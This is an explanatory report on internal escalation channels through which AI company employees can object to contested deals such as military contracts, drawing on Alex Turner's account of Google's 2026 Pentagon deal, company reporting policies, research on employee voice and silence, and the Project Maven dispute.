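# Internal escalation channels for contested AI deals and deployments

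## What an escalation channel is and how to judge one

AI companies sell to customers including armies, police forces and immigration agencies, and some of their employees object to some of these sales. An internal escalation channel is a set route by which an employee's concern about a deal or deployment reaches someone with authority over it. These channels matter most for contested deployments, meaning sales, contracts, releases or uses of an AI system that a group of the company's staff opposes. Some of the best-known disputes have been over military contracts, but staff have also objected to surveillance work and to the release of models they thought unsafe. The economist Albert Hirschman called trying to change an organization from within "voice" and leaving it "exit", and an employee who uses a channel is choosing voice.

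### One concern, six steps

Suppose an engineer who helps train a large language model hears from a colleague in sales over lunch that their company plans to sell the model to a defence ministry for use on a classified network. The company is due to sign the deal in a few weeks. She thinks the model makes too many mistakes to be used anywhere near a weapon, and she would object to that use even if it made none. Before her concern can affect the deal, it has to pass through six steps: learning of the deal, raising the concern, intake, assessment, decision, and a reply with some chance of appeal.

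An employee who learns of a contested deal in time to object is already lucky. Companies negotiate these contracts in confidence, and most of the people who build a model never see the list of its buyers. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner (2026) recounts trying for two months to keep Google from selling its Gemini models to the Pentagon without binding limits. Turner, then a research scientist at Google's main AI laboratory, learned of the signing from a Signal group chat at a quarter to midnight. By Turner's account, Google never announced the deal internally. Even a very good escalation channel cannot help an employee stop a contract she hears about only after it is signed.

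To raise the concern, she has to know that a route exists and believe that she won't lose her job for using it. AIWI, a group that campaigns for whistleblowers in AI, says it has evidence that many AI employees do not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting policies. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) gives the example of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw in a model and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer. The paper suggests that an ethics board could serve as a trusted contact point, which works only if staff know about the board and trust it. Without a contact point, people improvise. Turner emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud about an earlier worry over sales to the Department of Homeland Security, and none of them replied.

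Intake is clerical work, and a concern can easily get lost there. Somebody has to log the message, work out what sort of concern it is and send it to people who can deal with it. Under its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and to check for conflicts of interest before assigning it to a team. An executive who receives a direct message has no such duties.

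Someone then has to assess the concern, which requires knowing the contract terms, the intended use and the agency that will end up with the system. On classified work, most reviewers lack the clearance to see all of this. Reviewers who can't see the full terms end up assessing the sales team's description of the deal. Turner later published a proposed remedy, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*, which would give reviewers standing access to the full terms of the contracts they cover. It would also prevent anyone from using classification to hide from them a contract's existence, the agency buying the system or the stated purpose.

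The danger at the decision step is that nobody has to decide. The reviewers may have no way to reach the executive who signs the contract, or the executive may read their finding and leave it unanswered until the contract has gone through.

Replying is the easiest step for companies to skip. An engineer who hears nothing cannot tell whether someone considered and rejected her concern or lost it, and she has no decision to appeal. *Stifling Dissent*, the Project On Government Oversight's 2020 review of dissent procedures at six US government agencies, found that only some of them let staff appeal the first response. For outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes three levels of escalation: a designated senior employee responsible for safety, then an independent oversight body, then in exceptional cases a government body. The same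 sequence would suit an employee, though according to the paper the external levels may be hard to establish while the assessments remain voluntary.

### What a channel is not

A compliance hotline takes reports of wrongdoing in general. On its public page, *How to report a concern*, Microsoft offers a web portal, a fax number and a postal address, and allows anonymous reports where local law permits. A hotline can be the entry point to an escalation channel if whoever opens a report about a deal must pass it to someone who can change the deal.

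A company conducts a pre-contract review before it signs a deal, whether or not anyone objects. According to GeekWire, a Microsoft memo in November 2025 announced both a new section of the employee reporting portal, called "Trusted Technology Review", and a strengthened pre-contract review. An escalation channel and a pre-contract review work best together because reviewers can examine deals that no engineer has heard of, and an engineer may know things about the model that the reviewers never thought to ask about.

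Petitions go directly to top executives. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) describes a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, but Pichai had no duty to assess the letter or answer it.

A union demand aims at lasting bargaining power, though a single deal may prompt it. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported the start of such a campaign in May. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, reported that by 12 November the campaign had led to an application to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that handles disputes over union recognition. Unlike a petition, a ballot would legally bind the company to respect its result.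 But six months had passed without one, and the contract that prompted the campaign had been signed long before.

External whistleblowers take their concerns to a regulator, a legislator or the press, and the law protects only some of these disclosures. A regulator can enforce rules but usually has no say over a lawful sale that the company's engineers think is a mistake.

### Violation reports and policy objections

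A violation report is a claim that a deployment breaks a law, a contract or the company's own policy. In August 2025 the Guardian published allegations about a unit of the Israeli military that used Microsoft's services, and Microsoft opened a review. The following month, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, its president, Brad Smith (2025), told employees that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit within Israel's defence ministry. An employee could have reported the same allegations, and evidence could settle whether the customer had used the services in a way Microsoft forbids.

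A policy objection is a claim that a deployment is wrong or unwise even though it breaks no rule. Google's April 2026 deal with the Pentagon is a clear case. Axios reported in *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) that the agreement allows "all lawful use" of Google's model. Such "any lawful use" terms let a government customer use an AI system for every purpose the law allows, so the customer has very little to breach and employees have very little to report as a violation.

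A company can also change what counts as a violation by editing its own rules. Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and Turner recounts that the company removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. An engineer who protested against a weapons contract in 2019 could point to a broken rule, but by 2026 the same protest was an objection to policy. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that releasing a model without following the company's own safety protocol may violate no existing law, so what counts as a serious violation inside the company may not count as one to a regulator.

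Channels built for violations handle policy objections badly. Under OpenAI's policy, a misconduct investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and then tries to determine whether a legal or policy violation occurred. An investigator who applied this procedure to the engineer's objection would find no violation and close the case without considering whether the sale is a good idea. Microsoft's new route appears to have the same limit. Neowin's *Microsoft now lets employees raise concerns anonymously* reproduces the memo, in which the company invites reports of practices that staff believe "may violate the company's policies".

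The US government ran into this problem decades ago. Inspectors general, who investigate fraud and lawbreaking inside agencies, "are not to settle policy disputes", as the chairman of their council put it in 2018 (quoted by POGO). Under the State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the department's staff manual, diplomats can use the channel only to dissent on substantive foreign policy, and complaints about violations of law go to the inspector general. According to *The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history from AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, some early messages complained of waste and fraud, and the channel narrowed to policy as those complaints got their own routes.

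OpenAI has a separate track for what it calls AI safety concerns, and employees can use it to raise policy objections. The compliance team and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leadership or a board committee, or they may conclude that it raises "a business or policy decision" that the appropriate people have already made or are making. This review checks how the company made the decision, so it offers little to an employee who thinks that well-informed executives made the wrong choice.

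This is defensible, because a company cannot reopen every decision that an employee dislikes. OpenAI tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". POGO found a similar pattern in government, where agencies with a procedure for resolving dissent mostly deal with technical questions, such as reactor safety, that reviewers can hope to answer. The State Department's channel only makes sure that leaders hear the dissent. Deciding whether to sell a model to an army is more like foreign policy than reactor safety, so a realistic channel for policy objections would probably offer a timely hearing from the right person and a reply with reasons, but not a guaranteed verdict.

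### Advisory and binding powers

Some companies give the assessment to a review body, a standing group inside or attached to the company that checks proposed or existing deployments against stated rules. Leaders may ignore the opinion of an advisory body, but a binding body can stop or change the deployment. An override is a decision by leaders to go ahead despite an adverse finding.

A review body can have both advisory and binding powers. The one in Turner's framework is mostly advisory and cannot block a contract, but after an adverse finding on a proposed deal, the contract has to wait until the Chief Scientist or the chief executive has either begun to fix the problem or explained in writing why the company will proceed. All the company's AI staff then receive a yearly report of how many times leaders overrode the body. Its one binding power is over the tools that monitor how customers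 use the AI, which nobody may remove or weaken without its approval. The argument for binding powers is that leaders under pressure can ignore advice. But executives are unlikely to create a body that can veto deals that bring in revenue. Turner kept the design mild in the hope that Google would accept it, but Google did not adopt it.

### Four tests

Speed is the time to a decision by someone with authority, set against the time left before signature. Count from the day the company opens negotiations. Let *L* be the days until the employee learns of the deal, *A* the days to assess the concern (intake included), *D* the days to decide, and *S* the days until signature. The channel is fast enough only if

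*L* + *A* + *D* < *S*

Turner's case shows how quickly a channel may have to work. On 1 April 2026 he sent a version of the framework to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their subordinates warned him that an answer would take months. The press reported the deal on 27 April, which left 26 days, or 18 working days, for both assessment and decision. The State Department normally allows itself 30 to 60 working days for a substantive reply, which would have been far too slow. OpenAI's policy allows 30 days for an update on a misconduct report, which would have ended four days after the deal was reported, and sets no deadline for safety concerns. Turner's own timetable takes 14 business days and would have fitted if the reviewers had complete documents on the first day. It allows ten days for the review, two to report an adverse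 finding, and two for the Chief Scientist to act on it or pass it to the chief executive.

A channel can also pass the test by making *S* larger. Under the framework, reviewers can put a written hold on a contract for ten more business days. If reviewers have no such power, executives who want a deal badly enough can sign before even a quick review ends.

Signing is the right deadline because the company has much less bargaining power afterwards. Turner wrote of the signed agreement, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), that "Google affirms it can't veto usage". For a contract already in force, the deadline is the next renewal or chance to terminate.

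Independence depends on who appoints the reviewers, who pays them and who can dissolve the group, more than on titles. In Turner's framework, the Chief Scientist appoints all seven members and can remove any of them with a written explanation, and the company pays everyone involved. The body's protection is that the company must give its AI staff 30 days' notice before cutting the body's budget or closing it down. This makes the body modestly independent, and that independence depends heavily on the Chief Scientist.

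Retaliation risk covers any penalty for raising a concern, formal or informal. OpenAI lists dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities and harassment, as well as subtler treatment such as a pattern of isolating someone. Its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is reasonable, but a resentful manager could use that exclusion to disguise a reprisal. The State Department's written rules address this by barring any negative reference to a person's dissent from evaluation reports. In practice, some of the federal employees in POGO's review said they had suffered reprisals for using their agency's channel, while others said they had not. Anonymous reporting helps, but not much if only six people knew about the deal, because the reporter would be easy to identify.

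Effect means whether the company dropped, changed or delayed the deal, or left it as it was. A meeting with a vice president does not count. It is often hard to tell what caused the outcome, because protest, press coverage and the customer's own doubts arrive together. Microsoft cut off services in 2025, but its review followed a newspaper article, so the result is weak evidence for any internal channel. Counting blocked contracts can also understate a channel's effect, because sales staff who expect a strict review may never propose the worst deals.

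## What research finds about speaking up at work

An escalation channel only works if employees use it, and many employees with something to say never speak up. Organizational researchers have studied the decision to speak up since the 1970s, mostly in restaurants, offices and hospitals and only recently in technology companies. They know a good deal about why people keep quiet but much less about whether speaking up changes a company's decisions, which an engineer trying to stop a contract would most like to know.

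### Exit, voice and silence

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Albert Hirschman asked how people choose between leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice") when an organization they work for or buy from starts to get worse. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what. Complaints give them the detail, but complaining takes effort and can go badly for the speaker. Loyal members put off leaving and speak up in the hope of improving things from inside. Managers listen harder to someone who could easily leave, but where leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and managers stop hearing their complaints. An AI engineer with several job offers therefore has a lot of leverage, but she loses it if she accepts one.

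Later tests gave less clear results. *Quitting before leaving*, a 2008 study of 499 managers in the restaurant industry, treated the intention to leave as an early form of exit. Managers who meant to leave spoke up less, while emotional commitment to the company did not predict who spoke up. If AI staff behave the same way, those who plan to leave will start raising fewer objections well before they resign. McClean, Burris and Detert (2013), in *When Does Voice Lead to Exit?*, followed 136 restaurants over two periods and found that whether speaking up was followed by departures depended on the managers' ability and willingness to make changes. Inviting objections and then not acting on them may therefore lead staff to leave.

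Hirschman started from an individual weighing options, while Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken, management researchers at New York University, wanted to explain why whole workforces go quiet. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) summarizes their 2000 model of organizational silence, in which employees come to share a belief that speaking up is dangerous, pointless or both. They pick up this belief by swapping stories and watching what happens to colleagues who speak. It can then spread from one topic to another, so that people who saw a colleague suffer for questioning a promotion also stop mentioning product faults. Staying silent deepens their sense of futility, and they may end up in learned helplessness, giving up after repeated failures to change anything. *Sounds of Silence*, an NYU Stern magazine article on the theory, cites a survey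 of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organization encouraged people to express opinions openly.

In *Selling Issues to Top Management* (1993), Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford described how middle managers compete for top managers' limited attention, which they called issue selling. Sellers first judge whether the context is favourable. In later studies reviewed by Milliken and colleagues, staff thought it was favourable when they saw little to fear, the culture seemed supportive and top managers seemed willing to listen. Sellers then present the issue in terms that top managers care about. An engineer worried about civilian deaths, for example, might present them as a risk to the company's reputation. That may well get her a hearing, but an executive who accepts the argument has only agreed to avoid bad publicity, which the company could also do by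 keeping the contract secret.

### Why people keep quiet

Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees to find out how people decide whether to speak up. The employees worked in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and all were part-time MBA students at a large urban university. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought important, and only about half felt generally comfortable raising concerns at work. They most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss, but 22.5% had kept quiet about disagreements with company policies and decisions, and 20% about matters of ethics or fairness. The interviewers sorted the reasons for silence into eight groups, and most people gave more than one.

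| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 interviewees |
|---|---|
| Own lack of experience, tenure or rank | 32.5% |
| Fear of a negative label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Organization's structure or culture closed to upward communication | 30% |
| Fear of damaging relationships | 27.5% |
| Belief that speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 22.5% |
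| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |
| Unsupportive or unapproachable supervisor | 20% |

Dismissal and lost promotions, which whistleblower policies mainly address, rank near the bottom of the consequences employees fear. Milliken and colleagues suggest how being labeled a troublemaker can do comparable damage. Coworkers start to hear the employee's questions as attacks, leave her out of discussions and become slower to help. This makes her job harder, and eventually her performance suffers. Because this can happen without anyone ordering it, an investigator looking for an act of retaliation might find only that she wasn't invited to a series of meetings.

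Of the 34 people who had kept quiet about something, 26 said colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. An executive who has heard one objection to a deal therefore cannot infer that only one person objects. All these findings come from 40 volunteers describing their own motives, so the percentages are a rough guide to what people worry about and little evidence of how common each worry is elsewhere.

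Some of employees' caution about speaking up predates their job. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, used interviews at a large corporation and three further studies to examine the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. A blog summary of the paper, *Implicit voice theories* (2012), lists five such beliefs, which helped explain silence beyond what other factors could. Employees assume that the boss identifies with whatever they want to criticize, that they need solid data or a ready solution before they speak, that they must not go over the boss's head, that they must not embarrass the boss, and that speaking up will have bad consequences for them. Glassenberg (2012), in *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, a Harvard dissertation, describes employees as absorbing such beliefs from dealing with authority over time.

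An engineer who objects to a military contract is likely to break most of these rules at once. The executives who negotiated the deal are proud of it, she has no data because the terms are confidential, and the person who could stop the sale sits several levels above her manager. A company could relax two of the rules by telling staff that they may go over their manager's head and report a suspicion without proof, though staff might not believe it.

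### Fear and futility

Some employees stay silent because they fear that speaking up will hurt them, and others because they think it won't change anything. The two problems need different remedies, since an employee who feels safe may still see no reason to write a memo that nobody will act on.

In the surveys, employees cite futility at least as often as fear as a reason for not speaking up. Lean Blog's *Is Fear the Only Reason Employees Don't Speak Up at Work?* (2015) quotes a Harvard Business Review article on the 2009 Cornell National Social Survey, in which 26% of respondents had withheld information about problems or improvements because sharing it seemed futile and 20% because they feared personal consequences. At one large multinational, employees cited futility 1.8 times as often as fear as a reason for keeping ideas from a direct supervisor. The ranking depends on what counts as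 fear. In the New York interviews, people cited futility slightly more often than retaliation but less often than the fear of a bad label, which most people would also call fear.

These surveys mostly cover everyday suggestions. Detert, Burris and Harrison report, in a short article on myths about silence, that about 20% of employees had withheld even ordinary suggestions out of fear. Objecting to a deal that the chief executive has announced to investors is surely more frightening than suggesting a better rota. It probably also feels more futile, because the people making the decision are further removed from anyone the employee knows.

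Anonymity and rules against retaliation address fear, but they don't help employees who expect no answer. Anonymity can make that problem worse if the company has no way to reply. Prompt replies with reasons would help more, as would a record of earlier concerns and their outcomes. After three Google chief executives left Alex Turner's emails unanswered, colleagues who heard about it could conclude that writing was pointless, even if no one had threatened them.

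Fear of punishment and the belief that speaking up won't change anything can have the same cause. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries. The researchers found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key part in silence. A powerless employee has good reason to expect both punishment and no result, so giving reviewers real authority might reduce both worries in a way that a friendlier reporting form would not.

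### How managers respond

Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts at a restaurant chain about their general managers, then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. Staff spoke up more under managers who were open, meaning they visibly welcomed ideas, and under those with an inspiring, change-minded style. Among the shift managers, however, only openness still predicted speaking up once Detert and Burris controlled for how much each had spoken up before. Openness worked largely through psychological safety, the belief that speaking up will not bring personal harm.

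The effects were modest. According to Psych Safety's *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, a digest of the paper, leadership explained an extra 6% of the variation in voice among the crew and 2% among the shift managers. Detert and Burris thought these figures might be near the lower bound, because a cook can take the same skills to another restaurant, and a manager's openness may matter more to people who cannot easily change jobs. They also warned that announcing an open-door policy is no substitute for asking employees for their views.

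Openness is hardest to keep up when the message is unwelcome. In three studies reported in *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* and summarized in the Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication*, Burris (2012) distinguished supportive voice, which defends existing policies, from challenging voice, which tries to change them. In data from 281 restaurants, managers gave better ratings to employees who spoke up supportively and more often rated challengers as poor performers. Poor performers may complain more, so Burris addressed that objection with an experiment in which 45 business students and working professionals played the manager and read material from an employee who either challenged or supported a policy. They judged the challenger less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. Challengers also got lower ratings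 and less support in an exercise with 51 teams of undergraduates who ran an imaginary bookstore chain.

An objection to a contested deployment is challenging voice by definition. If the managers in these studies are typical, an employee who objects can expect a worse performance review from a manager who sincerely believes it is fair. A ban on retaliation that exempts honest performance management, as OpenAI's does, would not help her, because an honest manager can still be biased. To detect this bias, a company would have to compare objectors' ratings before and after they spoke up, or have someone outside the reporting line review those ratings.

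A good relationship with the boss does not seem to solve the problem. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee manager relationships* describes a study of prohibitive voice, which means objecting to how things are done or warning about risk. Employees who were close to their leaders did not raise more challenging messages, and the leaders were not more receptive to them, contrary to what the researchers expected.

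These findings support a route that avoids the direct manager, but who hears the concern also matters. In *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (2013), Detert, Burris and colleagues tested the idea that speaking up can help or hurt a unit depending on whether the listener is a peer or a superior, and inside or outside the unit. Burris had earlier said in UT Austin's *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (2009) that employees form cliques by department and tend to air their complaints only there. At an AI company, this would mean researchers agreeing with one another in a group chat about a contract that the sales team is about to close.

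### Whether speaking up works

Employees who expect speaking up to change nothing may be right, though there is much less evidence on whether it works than on why people stay silent. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing* (1995), Janet Near and Marcia Miceli sensibly count a report as effective if the wrongdoing stops within a reasonable time and at least partly because of the report. They argued that the outcome depends on the credibility and power of the people involved, the strength of the evidence, and how much the organization relies on the practice in question. The last factor makes objections to a large government contract less likely to succeed.

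Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied internal reporting on a much larger scale in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020). Using records from a major provider of company hotlines, they found that companies whose employees made more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in fines and settlements. A busy hotline is therefore more likely to be a good sign than a bad one. But the reports may not be what prevents the lawsuits, because a company that treats its staff decently and fixes problems early would attract more reports and also get into less legal trouble, even if the reports changed nothing. Fines and lawsuits also measure how well a company handles reports of violations, so they would not capture a dispute over a lawful sale that half the engineers consider wrong.

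Forrest Briscoe and co-authors have studied something closer to objections over company policy. Briscoe and Sean Safford, in *The Nixon-in-China Effect* (2008), traced how benefits for employees' domestic partners spread among large American companies while employee activists campaigned for them. Companies were more likely to adopt the benefits after a company known for resisting activists had done so. Briscoe, M. K. Chin and Donald Hambrick (2014) found that employees more often formed LGBT groups at companies with politically liberal chief executives. This makes it harder to judge what activism achieves. If staff organize where they expect a sympathetic hearing, companies with activists will change more often than others even when the activists add little. Partner benefits also cost an employer much less than giving up a defence contract would.

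*Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability* (Boag, Suresh and colleagues, 2022) characterizes 150 documented collective actions by technology workers and examines several successful campaigns in detail. It shows that such campaigns can succeed, but case collections like this one can't be used to calculate a success rate because they include only actions that somebody documented.

The public record is most likely to miss successes achieved in private. When an executive drops a deal after a private conversation with a worried engineer, the company has no reason to announce it, and the engineer has good reasons to keep it confidential. When the conversation fails, she may sign an open letter or talk to a reporter. So the public record overrepresents failures, and a reader who judged internal channels by the news would underrate them. Burris, McCune and Klinghoffer (2020) make a related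 point about how much employees speak up. After asking 6,000 people about it, they concluded that headlines about activist employees give an inaccurate picture of what goes on at work. But it is also convenient for a company to claim successes that nobody outside can see. Outsiders could check the claim only if the company kept a log of concerns and outcomes and let somebody independent read it.

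Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners from 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asking what had led their employers to take responsible AI more seriously. All 16 brought up publicity, particularly the fear of bad press. Several kept a list of other companies' public failures to use in internal arguments, and one called this the most effective thing of all. None mentioned collective action. Fear of the press can also backfire. One participant's company hid its responsible AI work in case a journalist found fault with it. This evidence suggests that internal voice depends partly on the possibility of external exposure, and that an employer that makes leaks impossible might also weaken its own channel.

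### What software engineers do with ethical concerns

Most research on silence comes from ordinary workplaces, but software engineers also keep quiet, even though they are better paid and can change jobs more easily than restaurant staff. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports on a survey of 421 developers, published in January by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position.

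Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) give the fullest account of what happens to such concerns in *It's about power*. In 2022 they surveyed 115 people, mostly experienced programmers, about ethical concerns with software they were asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concern was military use (17 respondents), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

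How companies responded to a concern depended on how much of the business it called into question. When one engineer noticed a problem in safety simulations for construction cranes, his company investigated at once and found a data entry error. Later he objected to rounding off GPS coordinates in a way that would have denied some people flood insurance, and proposed adding a third answer, "maybe", for properties on the boundary. The client told him she didn't care, and his manager threatened to fire him. An engineer at a payday lender did not raise his concern, because that would in effect have meant asking the founders to close the company. A contract to supply an army falls between the insurance feature and the payday lender. A large AI company could survive without the contract, but no change to the code would satisfy someone who thinks the customer should not have the system.

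Some engineers got their way by issue selling. A machine learning researcher feared that his team's work on facial identification, which picks one person out of many records, would be used for surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small for the job and steered it towards verification, the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. The project changed direction, and nobody outside the team could have known that an ethical objection lay behind it, so public records miss successes like this. The company still had no stated rule against facial identification, and a later manager with a bigger budget could restart the work.

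Others refused. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not endanger patients with a rushed update, and management reconsidered whether it needed the update. Some people did the work badly on purpose. A few moved to other projects, including an engineer who said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it." One respondent's company let anybody decline work on software for military use. Opt-outs like these let employees avoid acting against their conscience and help the company keep them, but they rarely affect the deal.

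Refusing work or leaving had mixed results. One contractor turned down a contract, saw the company hire someone else, and later felt it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do the job badly. In two other cases, engineers thought their departure had ended a project or heard that the client had cancelled it. Those projects were vulnerable because they were already struggling and the engineers were hard to replace. Large companies are less vulnerable to departures. Widder and colleagues note that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, spoke of losing some of his favourite employees over a contract with US immigration authorities, but the contract continued.

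Whether people acted on their concerns depended in large part on money. Engineers with savings or no dependents found it easier to act, and one had just received a life insurance payment after his father's death. An interviewee pointed out that Indian engineers on H-1B visas, which tie foreign workers to an employer, may have to leave the United States if they cannot find another job quickly. Another, who worked in the aid sector, said his contract prevented a director from firing him, but the director told him his career in the sector was more or less over. Ordinary retaliation policies don't cover such a threat, because the penalty comes from future employers. Several respondents also found friendly bosses harder to confront than distant ones, and one interviewee said working remotely had made it easier to escalate.

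The engineers Widder and colleagues interviewed could usually recognize a problem but mostly lacked the power to get anyone to act on it. The study recruited people who already had concerns and chose to describe them, so it does not measure how often this happens. Only one interviewee worked for a big technology company, and many were contractors with less job security than a salaried AI researcher. The pattern is still plausible for the large laboratories.

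### Ethics teams and what counts as in scope

Even people hired to raise these issues can struggle to influence product teams. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former responsible AI staff at technology companies. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviewees found product teams friendly enough but had little authority over them and had to rely on personal relationships to get results. One interviewee very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

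Three things limited the ethics staff's influence. Product managers worked to launch dates, and teams often brought in the ethics staff after the model was trained, when a serious change would mean a delay. Companies rewarded staff for improving numbers such as revenue and monthly users, and the ethics staff had no comparable measure of their work. One former intern had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful product alone than by slowing it down, and never saw evidence that strong. Companies also reorganized often, which made it harder for the ethics staff to know whom to call. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

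The risk of speaking up fell on individuals. One interviewee had started the AI ethics work at his company but left it because he expected to be the one who found a problem just before a launch, and he saw nothing in place to protect him. Others said that women and people of colour were more exposed, because they felt more obliged to speak and because colleagues treated them worse when they did. A specialist team also doesn't help much if nobody has heard of it. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers they knew at large technology firms whether they had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Of the six who replied, only one had.

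The people in a meeting decide whether an objection belongs there before anyone decides whether to act on it. Widder, Dabbish and colleagues (2024), in *Power and Play*, call the freedom to raise broad criticism a "license to critique". To study it, they had 16 people, in three corporate teams and one activist group, play a card game about what could go wrong with imaginary AI products. In interviews afterwards, 15 of the players compared the game with ethics discussions in their ordinary work.

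The corporate players described a boundary they called scope. A colleague can call a concern out of scope without saying it is wrong. Bias in a model was in scope because the team could measure and fix it. The climate impact of large language models was out of scope, and one participant who had seen someone raise it said it was ignored because management had already told the teams to use the models. Company assessment forms reinforced the boundary with narrow questions about the system under review. Some engineers also left ethics to the specialist committee. A policy objection to a customer would be out of scope for nearly all these reasons, so an employee may never find out whether her managers agree with her.

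Who was present also affected how freely players felt they could speak. One player said she would not have felt comfortable raising worker exploitation or the surveillance software on company laptops with managers present, and another felt free to talk about risky subjects because her boss was not there. An employee without an engineering background doubted herself when a veteran engineer said something she thought was wrong. But in the one team that played with its manager, the staff said they spoke freely, which they attributed partly to their past work together on a formal ethics team. So hierarchy does not have to silence people, although a game with 16 volunteers is weak evidence for how to prevent it. The researchers doubted that such games would change any product directly, but they thought players might discover which colleagues shared their concerns, which would be useful to anyone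 planning a petition.

More recent work suggests that many staff never form an objection. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings at one technology organization whose governance team had built templates, workflows and training for responsible AI. Most of the data scientists ignored these resources. In the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing, and one team filled in its assessment afterwards to show clients that it had complied. The researchers then used a language model to write short, surprising stories of harm from the kinds of systems that participants worked on, and tested the stories with 29 practitioners. People who read them spent about ten times as long thinking about possible harms as people who read generic stories, and they identified more kinds of harm.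 The experiment did not test whether participants would later object to a real product.

A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment marked a product as sensitive, a committee had to approve it. These interviewees mostly liked the arrangement because it caught problems that nobody on the product team had the training to notice, and no employee had to take the risk of speaking first.

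## Google from Project Maven to Project Nimbus, 2018 to 2025

Thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a military contract, although they had no formal channel for doing so. After the company agreed to let the contract lapse, it set up review committees of this kind in 2018. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government, even though its own lawyers and advisers had already raised the main concerns about the deal.

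### The drone contract

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones recorded more video than its analysts could watch. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* describes the initial goal as software that could identify objects in as many as 38 categories and let analysts track individuals as they came and went. Google said it was supplying programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, to help recognize objects in unclassified images. The system flagged images for a person to review, and a spokesperson called the use "non-offensive". The Intercept (2018) described the purpose as helping analysts to target bombing strikes against the Islamic State. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the person reviewing the flagged images might be using them to select targets for strikes.

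Google won the Project Maven contract in September 2017, and most of its staff did not know. According to The Intercept, the company tried to conceal its role by working through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. In late February 2018 somebody shared information about the project on an internal mailing list, and the press had the story within about a week. Employees had learned of the contract five months too late to contest its signing, but they had a year until their next deadline, its expiry in March 2019. That was far more time than Alex Turner had in 2026.

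They had no obvious channel for the objection, because Google was still drafting its policies on military uses of machine learning. Some asked questions at a company-wide meeting, where Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, defended the deal. Others wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Their letter, which sUAS News published as *Google employees petition against Project Maven* (2018), mentions Greene's assurance that the technology would not "operate or fly drones". The signatories asked Pichai to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

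A company spokesman responded that most people had signed before Google could explain the project, according to a New York Times report excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Greene and other employees then held several sessions with speakers for and against Maven, and staff kept signing, reaching nearly 4,000 by mid-May. Google had also promised an update on its ethics policy within a few weeks, but none had appeared. One employee told Gizmodo (2018) that the ethical concerns "should have been addressed before we entered this contract".

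About a dozen employees resigned that month. Hirschman noted that departures usually leave managers guessing at the cause, but many of these employees wrote down their reasons, and colleagues collected them in an internal document. Some objected to any military work. Others thought that people, not algorithms, should do work that could end in a killing. Others said that executives had become less open about business decisions and less willing to listen. One told Gizmodo, "I wasn't happy just voicing my concerns internally."

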